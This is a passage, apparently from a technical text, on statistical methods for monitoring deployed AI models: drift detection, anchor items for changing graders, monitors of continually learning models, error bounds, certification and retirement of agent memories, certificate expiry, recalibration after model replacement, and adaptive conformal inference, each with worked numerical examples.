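Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test for harmful changes, meaning those that raise the model's error rate by more than a chosen amount, and ignore changes that leave it about the same. The brighter images would not trigger an alarm, but the new guideline could. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, apply another test to the same problem and find that the expected detection delay shrinks as the harm grows. This approach needs true labels throughout. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution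 Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed by combining a few true ones with a model's predictions.

Input alarms remain useful for deciding where to look. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, use them to decide how many labels to request. The labels then give an upper bound on the error rate over a recent window of uses. If the bound is too high, the system stops acting alone and hands cases to people, and it may go back to an earlier version or retrain. In tests on three data streams, including one of tissue images from several hospitals, this approach kept safety violations close to zero and outperformed monitoring that only raised an alarm.

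The guarantee depends on choosing the labelled cases uniformly at random within the window. Its advantage is that a lack of evidence leads to caution, whereas an alarm may stay silent only because there are too few labels. However, the method needs many labels when the permitted rate is low. Even the ordinary binomial bound needs 299 clean labels to show a rate below 1%. Those take the radiologists three days, by which time the window contains 30,000 scans. A limit that stays valid under continuous checking needs more labels. The limit also describes only past scans and doesn't cover the next one if conditions have just changed.

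### A grader that changes

The discussion so far has assumed that the labels are correct. A grader can miss violations at a constant rate, as in a fixed test, but it can also change during monitoring, and a change in the grader looks the same as a change in the tool.

Suppose an AI model replaces the radiologists as grader, and the model's provider then updates it. If the new version is stricter and flags 3% of scans when only 0.5% are violations, the alarm will sound and the hospitals may withdraw a tool that works well. If it is more lenient and catches only a third of violations, the tool's real violation rate can rise to 3% while the recorded rate stays at 1%.

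Li's solution is a set of anchors, old items with fixed human scores. At regular intervals, the current grader rescores a randomly chosen anchor. A second running balance tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones, compared with the gap at the start. The anchors and their human scores stay fixed whatever the product does, so only a change in the grader can move the gap. Ville's inequality limits false alarms here too, and it doesn't require the gaps to be i.i.d.

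Li's rule attributes an alarm to the product if only the main balance triggers one. If the anchor balance triggers an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the main alarm, the rule attributes the problem to the grader.

Li tested this on ratings of chatbot answers, with two real changes to the grader. In the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro without notice, and the monitor correctly identified a change in the grader in all 60 runs. In the second, the grader was given a stricter prompt, which lowered the product's scores and set off the main alarm. With a waiting period of 300 items, the monitor correctly attributed the drop to the grader in 110 of 120 runs. In the other ten, a team that followed the verdict would have looked for a fault in the product when there was none. When Li repeated the experiment with summaries of texts, the stricter prompt changed the scores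 more, and all 240 verdicts were correct.

The anchors have to react faster than the main monitor, or the waiting period will end too soon. A longer wait reduces wrong verdicts but delays the response to real faults. The rule also can't detect when the tool and the grader get worse together, because it attributes the problem to the grader whenever both alarms sound within the waiting period. The anchors also miss grader errors that affect only kinds of cases they don't include. For example, if the new grader misjudges only scans of children and no anchor shows a child, the gap won't move, and the rule will wrongly indicate that the tool has changed.

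A hospital could use the same method with human graders by adding scans whose diagnoses are already settled to the radiologists' daily sample. It would need enough of these scans that the radiologists don't remember the diagnoses.

### Monitors of models that keep learning

The AI Act's exception for planned changes allows some systems to keep learning without a new assessment, which makes the monitor more important. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a monitor can fail. The study used general-purpose forecasting models on public weather, electricity and traffic data. An add-on program corrected each model's forecasts as new data came in, and the monitor tracked the same errors that the add-on learned from.

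The monitor ranked each new error among the earlier ones and kept a running balance based on the ranks. If the errors are exchangeable, Ville's inequality limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%. But each forecast covered the next 96 time steps, and the next forecast covered 95 of the same steps, so one unusual event affected many errors in a row. Errors close together in time therefore resembled each other much more than distant ones, which means they were not exchangeable.

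To isolate the effect of overlapping forecasts, Han and colleagues simulated data in which nothing changed and kept the scoring rule fixed at the truth. The balance reached the alarm threshold in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when every forecast had fresh data, as the 5% level allows, and in 58 or 59 when forecasts overlapped. On the real data, it reached the threshold in all 180 runs. In a comparison of shortened series, keeping only every 96th error cut the share of alarms from about 65% to about 4%. This fits the explanation that overlap causes false alarms, although nobody knows how many of the alarms on real data were false.

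The scan tool's test would have the same problem if its outcomes overlapped. Suppose a different tool predicts each day whether a patient will become critically ill within four days. If it misses a case, it is wrong four days in a row, and the balance is multiplied by 3⁴, or 81. If missed cases begin on 0.25% of days, 1% of predictions are wrong and the certificate is true. Yet the first missed case alone sets off the alarm if it comes within about the first 70 predictions, which happens 16% of the time. The test works without independence only if the chance of a wrong prediction stays at or below 1% whatever the earlier outcomes were. Here, after one wrong prediction, the next is very likely to be wrong too. Scoring only every fourth day fixes this but discards three quarters of the labels.

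On the real data, the original models' errors also set off the monitor when nothing was learning from them, so learning was not the only cause of the alarms that Han and colleagues observed. In one simulation, however, learning did cause false alarms. The add-on was still estimating how noisy the data were, and the monitor responded to its improving estimates as if the data had changed. It raised false alarms in all 60 runs, compared with 1 to 3 of 60 when the noise estimate stayed fixed.

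Learning can also hide a real change. The add-on adjusted to a lasting change within 96 steps, and its errors then looked normal again, while the unmodified model's errors stayed high. A hospital that uses a learning tool would therefore benefit from running a frozen copy alongside it and monitoring both. The frozen copy may even be more accurate. When feedback was delayed, as it would be in practice, the add-on's forecasts were less accurate than the unmodified model's in 29 of 30 comparisons.

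Some automatic responses to an alarm reset parts of the add-on, which sometimes made its forecasts much worse or disrupted it when nothing was wrong. A manufacturer that plans to automatically retrain or roll back a medical tool should test that response as well as the alarm.

### How small errors add up

Even a monitor with the right design has slightly wrong inputs. Cho and Sun calculate how much this matters. They study systems in which one AI model proposes answers and another program checks them, and a running balance decides when to release an answer. Suppose no single result can multiply the balance by more than M. Suppose also that, at every step, the total variation distance between the actual distribution of results and the assumed one is at most ε. Then the chance of a false decision within T steps is at most

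α(1 + Mε)ᵀ

Each step can raise the average multiplier from 1 to at most 1 + Mε, so the bound over T steps is (1 + Mε)^T. The paper illustrates the formula with M = 1, but a working monitor needs a larger M, because with M = 1 a balance that starts at 1 never grows and can't reach any threshold above 1.

For the scan tool, M is 3. Suppose its true violation rate is exactly 1%, and mistaken labels raise the recorded rate to 1.1%, so ε is 0.001. The formula's limit on the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 10% after 230 labels. After 1,000 labels, or ten days, it reaches 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee. To keep the limit at 10% for a year, ε would have to be below about six in a million. No hospital can measure its labelling errors that precisely.

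The formula holds for every monitor of this kind, so it can greatly overstate the risk of a false alarm for a particular one. For the test with multipliers of 3 and 0.98, a more exact calculation shows that the chance of a false alarm at a recorded rate of 1.1% is at most 8%, however long the test runs. At that rate, the logarithm of the balance still falls on average, so most runs move away from the threshold.

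Larger errors can make a false alarm inevitable. If the true violation rate is 0.9% and radiologists wrongly record another 1% of scans as violations, the recorded rate is 1.9%. The balance then grows on average and eventually triggers a false alarm. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by having a second radiologist check each recorded violation, about two scans a day at these rates.

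## Agent memories that go out of date

The scan tool was a single artifact that received 100 labels a day. An agent that stores its past work relies on many small artifacts. Each can go wrong separately, and each gets only a few of the labels.

Suppose a customer asks the customer-service agent whether she can return a laptop. The agent looks up the order, finds the product category and reads the refund policy for that category. If it stores the result, it can skip these steps when the next customer asks. This saves money. It can also make answers more accurate, because a stored answer takes one step and every extra step of reasoning is another chance to make a mistake. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model Qwen3-8B answered 63% of two-step questions correctly, 31% of three-step ones and 19% of four-step ones. But after the company changes its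 refund policy, the agent keeps giving the old answer.

### From certification to retirement

Zhou and colleagues propose certifying each stored item separately, in a cycle of five steps:

1. The agent works out an answer in full, a verifier confirms it, and the agent stores it as a candidate.
2. The agent keeps reasoning in full, but on each matching question it also retrieves the stored answer. The verifier checks both answers on a random share of questions.
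3. When the evidence is strong enough, the agent starts answering from memory.
4. The verifier keeps checking a random share of those answers.
5. If too many are wrong, or if somebody announces a relevant change, the agent retires the item. A new candidate then starts from step 1 with no evidence in its favour.

The verifier must be exact, such as a database lookup or a set of tests for a program.

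A stored item can be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate than full reasoning, because it is cheaper. Suppose full reasoning takes m steps and is right with probability a, and a wrong answer costs as much as L steps. The item is worth using if its reliability, the probability that it gives the right answer, exceeds

a − (m − 1)/L

With three steps, 90% accuracy and a cost of 40 steps per wrong answer, the break-even reliability is 85%.

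In practice, nobody knows the exact value of a. If the developer estimates it from 100 runs and uses the estimate in the test, an item exactly at break-even passes 25% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Zhou and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing the answers with the item and with full reasoning to the same question. For each question the verifier checks, they count the steps the item saves, add L if only the item's answer is right, and subtract L if only the full-reasoning answer is right. They use the total to update a running balance like the scan tool's, and the agent starts using the item when the balance reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, an item that is no better than full reasoning reaches that balance with probability at most δ.

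The balance has to restart at 1 whenever the relevant facts change. Otherwise, evidence about the old facts would help certify an answer that is now wrong, which happened 11 times in the experiments run without restarts.

### Why counting votes is slow

Many memory systems use a simpler method and count successes against failures. ExpeL (2024) gives each new item a score of 2, adds 1 for each vote in favour, subtracts 1 for each vote against, and deletes the item when its score reaches zero. ACE (2026) flags an item once it has at least as many harmful votes as helpful ones.

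Suppose the stored refund procedure is right in 95% of uses. Then the company changes its policy for laptops only, and the procedure is right in 75% of uses. ExpeL's score for the outdated procedure still rises, by an average of 0.5 per use (0.75 − 0.25) instead of 0.9 (0.95 − 0.05). Even if the procedure had been this unreliable from the start, there would be at least an 89% chance that ExpeL's rule would never delete it, and at least a 50% chance that ACE's would never flag it.

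Past success makes deletion even less likely. After 95 successes and 5 failures, an item's score in ExpeL is 92. If the item now fails in 25% of uses, its score has practically no chance of ever reaching zero. Even if it fails in 75% of uses, the score takes about 184 uses to reach zero.

Some systems put a cap on the credit that an item can build up. Such a counter is equivalent to one that measures evidence of staleness, goes up after each failure, goes down after each success and never drops below zero. Statisticians call this a CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It works like the scan tool's balance with resets, except that it adds logarithms instead of multiplying. The best amounts to add and subtract depend on how much likelier each result is from a stale item than from a good one. For a failure rate that rises from 5% to 25%, they are

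- after a failure, ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ +1.61
- after a success, ln(0.75/0.95) ≈ −0.24

One failure should therefore weigh about as much as seven successes. Equal weights would be right if the failure rate rose from 5% to 95%.

With weights of 7 and 1, the evidence of staleness falls by an average of 0.6 per use while the item is good and rises by an average of 1.0 once it is stale. With equal weights, it falls by an average of 0.9 while the item is good and still falls by 0.5 once it is stale, so the counter retires the stale item only after an unusual run of failures. The table shows the average number of verified uses before each counter retires the stale item, at two thresholds.

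| Weight of a failure and a success | One false retirement per 160,000 uses | One false retirement per 3 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | about 230 | about 720 |
| 7 and 1 | 41 | 54 |

Each one-point increase in the equal-weight threshold makes false retirements about 19 times rarer but triples the delay. With the right weights, the same protection against false retirements requires only 13 more uses.

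The ratio of seven to one applies only to this example. If an item's failure rate rises from 20% to 90%, a success should weigh more than a failure. The best weights differ between items, and the developer must choose them before knowing how often an item will fail once it is stale. If the developer knows only a range for that rate, Zhou and colleagues show that weights based on the lowest rate in the range give the shortest worst-case delay.

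### Edited facts and revised programs

To compare the methods, Zhou and colleagues wrote 18,000 questions about a knowledge base and repeatedly edited its facts. None of the methods was notified of the edits. The questions were of 300 kinds, and each took two to four steps to answer. The researchers replayed streams of 200,000 questions with five open models and verified a random 10% of the results. The table gives the number of stale answers per 10,000 questions. A stale answer is a wrong answer from an item that was right when the agent stored it.

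| Model | ExpeL's rule | ACE's rule | Certified memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 967 | 946 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 795 | 783 | 85 |
| Granite-8B | 657 | 650 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 298 | 294 | 42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 480 | 445 | 51 |

The counters gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers. The comparison covers only the counters' deletion rules, not the complete systems. In ExpeL and ACE, a language model casts the votes, but in this comparison each verified use counted as one vote.

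The gap is partly due to the counters putting items into use at once, which lets them answer more questions from memory. A test of detection alone applied each rule to the same 156 stale items. At the end of the streams, the counters still had about half of these items in use, compared with 2% for the weighted rule. With each delay capped at 10,000 uses, the average detection delay was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the weighted rule.

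The counters' delay probably came mostly from old credit, because these items failed 75% to 90% of the time on average once they were stale. In a separate set of 217 partly stale items, the best weights for a failure were between 5 and 7, as the theory predicts. But a capped counter with equal weights needed only 1.2 to 1.5 times as many uses as the best weights did, so capping the credit may matter more in practice than finding the exact weights.

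Overall accuracy hardly shows the problem. Qwen3-8B was right 38% of the time without a memory, 61% to 62% with the counters, and 65% with certified memories when it received notice of every edit. A company that looked only at accuracy might not notice that the system with counters gave over 900 stale answers per 10,000 questions, while the one with certified memories gave none.

Storing the sequence of lookups instead of the answer also reduces stale answers. When the agent kept every stored answer forever, it gave 1,290 stale answers per 10,000 questions. When it reran the stored lookups on the current facts, it gave 95, without any certificate or monitoring.

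The gap was larger on programming tasks, where the agent stored programs that had passed their tests and reran them on later requests. Meanwhile, the researchers revised the requirements and changed some of Python's functions. The counters gave 35 to 73 times as many stale answers as certified memories did. Most of the programs had never failed before they went stale, so a single failure was strong evidence of a change, but the counters treated it as just one failure against many earlier successes.

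But certification does not always increase accuracy. In a test on real changes from 1992 to 2016 in Wikidata, a public database, a typical year changed only about 3% of the answers to a given kind of question. The counters put 149 to 207 items below break-even into use per stream, compared with 0.1 for certified memories, and gave about three times as many stale answers as certificates that restart after each change. They were still 3.5 percentage points more accurate. When facts rarely change, an unproven item is usually right, and a system waiting for a certificate relies more on full reasoning, which makes more mistakes.

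A certified item can also be wrong fairly often. In the main experiment, 10% to 11% of the answers from certified memories were wrong, and most of these came from items that were still above break-even. The certificate only limits the chance that a useless item goes into use. At δ = 0.05, there were no false certifications in the 5,779 periods between edits in which one could have occurred. If the agent's errors in matching questions to stored items also count, there were false certifications in 0.26% of periods.

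### How much use a certificate can cover

Facts may change before certification is finished. Suppose the developer wants to tell an item that is right 99% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, with δ = 0.05. Each verified success multiplies the balance by 0.99/0.95, or 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, which cancels 39 successes. If the item really is 99% reliable, the logarithm of the balance rises with each audit by an average of

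KL = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.0247

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one audit reveals about which of the two rates is true. The balance has to reach 1/δ, or 20, so the number of audits needed is about

ln(1/δ)/KL = 3.00/0.0247 ≈ 121

The binomial bound appears to need fewer tests, since 59 are enough to show a failure rate below 5%, but the item must pass all of them. An item that is 99% reliable has only a 55% chance of doing that, and the developer can't just start again if it fails.

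At ten audits a day, 121 audits take 12.1 days. Suppose the facts change at random times, once every 30 days on average. The probability that nothing has changed in the last t days is then e^(−t/30). A use falls under a valid certificate only if the last change was more than 12.1 days ago, so the share of uses covered is

e^(−12.1/30) ≈ 67%

If the agent knows about each change, it answers the other third of the questions by full reasoning. Otherwise, it answers some of them from the old memory until an alarm causes it to stop using that memory.

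The share depends heavily on how often the verifier checks the item:

| Audits of the item | One change a month | One change a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 a day | 96% | 99.7% |
| 10 a day | 67% | 97% |
| 1 a day | 2% | 72% |
| 1 a week | almost none | 10% |

An item that gets one audit a week takes more than two years to certify. Rarely used items, even good ones, may therefore change before anyone can certify them.

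A better test would not help much. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as δ shrinks, no method that keeps the risk of a false certification below δ can cover a larger share, however many candidates it tries and whether or not anyone announces the changes. A good item looks too much like a bad one until the evidence builds up. The proof assumes that the only evidence about an item is its own verified results, and that good items are no more reliable than the stated 99%. Zhou and colleagues also calculated the uncovered share exactly for 2,520 combinations of settings, and a test that restarts after each change came within about 6% of the limit in all of them.

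Each additional audit helps less and less when a few questions are much more common than the rest, because random audits go mostly to items that are already certified. In the main experiment, the i-th most common kind of question came up with frequency proportional to 1/i^1.2. With that distribution, once most uses have a certificate, halving the share of uses without one takes roughly 64 times as many audits.

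A lower standard requires far fewer audits, and telling 99% reliability from 80% takes only about 17. The developer can also compare the stored answer with the fully reasoned one. If the two match, both are right or both are wrong, so using the stored answer saves steps without losing accuracy, and nobody has to check whether they are right. In an example where the answers always agree, Zhou and colleagues show that 59 comparisons can certify the item without any audits. A test that relied only on auditing one question in ten would need at least 584 questions. The advantage is small unless the answers nearly always agree, and the comparison shows only that the item is worth using in place of full reasoning, not that either is reliable.

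### A date, a known change or an alarm

A certificate can expire on a fixed date, when somebody learns of a relevant change, or when an alarm sounds.

An expiry date requires no labels and no knowledge of the change, which makes it easy to write into law, as the EU did with its four- and five-year limits. But it doesn't catch changes that come before it, and it discards items that are still good. With one change a month on average, 21% of certificates with a seven-day limit would become false before they expired. The developer would also have to discard a certificate after seven days when it took twelve days to earn. Some memory systems have a hidden expiry date because an item's score decays whenever the agent doesn't use it. With one plausible setting, such a system deletes, after about four uses on average, a perfectly reliable item that answers 1% of questions.

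The expiry date can depend on how fast conditions are changing. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studies actions that a checker approves shortly before a system carries them out. It calculates how many steps an approval lasts by dividing the distance to the safety limit by the average size of recent changes. If a sensor network may lose up to 10% of its messages, now loses 6% and has been changing by half a percentage point per step, an approval lasts eight steps. In simulations of five systems with an eight-step delay, this rule cut the share of approvals that had expired by the time of use from 3.4–24.7% to 0–1.8%. Part of the improvement may come from letting fewer actions through. A sudden jump in conditions can still make an approval wrong before it expires.

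Another option is to retest the item on its expiry date instead of discarding it. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the words that agents use with each other. If one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases and the two understand the term differently, the instruction fails without any error message. The method shows both agents the same examples and certifies a term if an upper limit on how often the agents contradict each other is at most 5%. In a simulation with six terms, one agent's meaning for one term changed partway through. When the certified list stayed fixed, disagreement rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. With regular retests, the changed term dropped off the list and disagreement returned to about 2%.

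The average of 4.6% was below the 5% limit for a single term, so a check on average disagreement could have missed the problem. Schoenegger and colleagues also note that rarely used terms may fail certification for lack of data. Their certification test is slightly too lenient because it uses the Wilson interval, which is approximate. A term can pass after 52 comparisons without a contradiction, whereas the binomial bound requires 59. A term with a true contradiction rate just above 5% has a 6.9% chance of passing after 52.

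Expiring a memory when a known change happens is faster than waiting for a set date, but somebody has to notice the change and recognise that it matters. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) studied libraries of skills, which are written procedures that agents reuse for tasks such as setting up a server. Checking every web address, version number and setting in a skill gave false alarms in 40% of cases where nothing important had changed. The paper's program, SkillGuard, first works out which of these the procedure depends on, and ignores those in comments and examples. It gave no false alarms in 599 such cases.

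SkillGuard still missed many real changes. Given a list of changes, it matched 76% of them to the affected skills with the best language model and 24% with the worst. In a live scan of 49 skills, it found 12 of the 22 that were out of date. With the best model, it caught every changed address and version number but only 60% to 67% of changes to settings and data formats. It can also miss unwritten assumptions and changes that show up only when the agent runs the procedure.

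An alarm based on verified results can catch such changes, but only after the item has led to wrong answers and the verifier has checked some of them. Detecting a rise in failures from 5% to 25% takes 41 audits, which is about four days at ten audits a day but more than nine months at one a week.

Zhou and colleagues measured how well an alarm makes up for missed announcements. The table gives stale answers per 10,000 questions:

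| Edits announced | Retirement on announcement only | With an alarm as well |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

When someone announces every edit, retiring the affected item each time leaves no stale answers. But the announcements in this experiment were unusually good, because they covered exactly the edits that changed a correct answer. A software vendor's list of changes is much less precise. Retiring an item after every announcement can also be wasteful. In the Wikidata test, it lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points because most edits affected only a few of an item's answers.

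An agent should retire a frequently used memory after any announced change that affects many of its answers, and keep an alarm running to detect other changes. A rarely used memory has too few audits for an alarm to work, so the agent should store the method and rerun it, or reason in full each time.

### Choose the new model, then calibrate

After a certificate expires, the developer has to test again. If the developer also replaces the model, it matters whether calibration comes before or after the replacement. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) studied a question-answering service that returns a set of possible answers. The target was for at most 10% of these sets to miss the right answer. They replaced the service's language model with one a third of the size. When they calibrated the threshold on the new model's scores for fresh questions, 8.9% of the sets missed the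 right answer. When they calibrated on the old model's scores and then replaced the model, 15.4% did.

Old thresholds failed in the same way when Shihab and colleagues kept training their models.

An alarm might not have revealed the mistake. With 100 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the certified limit on the miss rate was 17.5%, because a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. A miss rate of 15.4% is well above the target but below that limit, so an alarm designed to detect rates above the limit should not sound.

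The developer must also choose the new configuration before drawing the calibration questions. Trying several models on the same questions and certifying the best one repeats the mistake made with the 20 prompts. Dubey and Huo count every certification attempt against the permitted error, including those the developer discards.

The Bonferroni correction would divide that permitted error equally among the certificates, but the developer would have to know how many the system will need. If nobody knows, the r-th can have an error probability of

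6δ/(π²r²)

These add up to δ however long the series continues. Zhou and colleagues use the same schedule for successive tests of one stored item. Later tests need more audits. In the example with 99% and 95% reliability, the first certificate takes about 141 audits and the tenth about 327. At ten audits a day, the tenth takes 33 days, which is longer than the average time between changes. The developer can instead allow a 5% error in each period between changes. This keeps the requirement at 121 audits, but over a long enough time some certificate will almost certainly be false.

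Dubey and Huo run a single alarm through all the replacements without resetting its balance, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the alarm's permitted error plus the total for the certificates. Resetting the balance after each replacement would help find faults in the new version, as it would with the scan tool, but each reset needs its own share of the permitted error.

### Adjusting the threshold after every use

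The main alternative to expiry is adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021. It adjusts the threshold after every use instead of certifying one, making it more conservative after a miss and less conservative after a success.

Let α be the target miss rate, and let αₜ be the miss rate that the system aims for at use t when it sets its threshold from earlier scores. After the use, errₜ is 1 if the system missed the right answer and 0 if it didn't. The update is

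αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next answer sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes therefore cancel one miss, which is the right balance for a 10% miss rate.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over T uses, the total change in αₜ is γT times the gap between the target and the average miss rate. But αₜ can't move far. If it falls to zero or below, the system returns every possible answer and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. If it reaches 1, the system returns an empty set and must miss, so it falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

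|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT)

With these settings and a starting value α₁ of 10%, the average over 10,000 uses is within 1.8 percentage points of the target. The proof uses only arithmetic, so this bound holds without exchangeability, under any kind of drift, and even if an adversary chooses the questions.

The method needs the correct answer soon after each use. Radiologists re-read only 1% of the scan tool's scans, so the method would learn nothing from the other 99%. For an agent whose mistakes are discovered months later, it would adjust much too late.

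The guarantee also allows bad periods. Over 1,000 uses, the limit on the gap is 18 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. After a long run of easy questions, αₜ may be close to 1, and the system could then miss more than 200 times in a row before it became cautious enough to stop. Those misses might all fall on the customers of one shop. The system can also reach the right average with useless answer sets, by returning every possible answer most of the time and an empty set the rest. An agent that takes actions has no answer set to enlarge, so it would need to adjust something else, such as how readily it hands a case to a person.

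Finally, the average describes a series of thresholds and gives no bound for the one in use today. As Dubey and Huo point out, such methods have no certificate to preserve, and because they keep adjusting through a harmful change, the company cannot tell from their output that one has occurred. It would have to track the size of the answer sets, or αₜ, to find out that its model had become worse.
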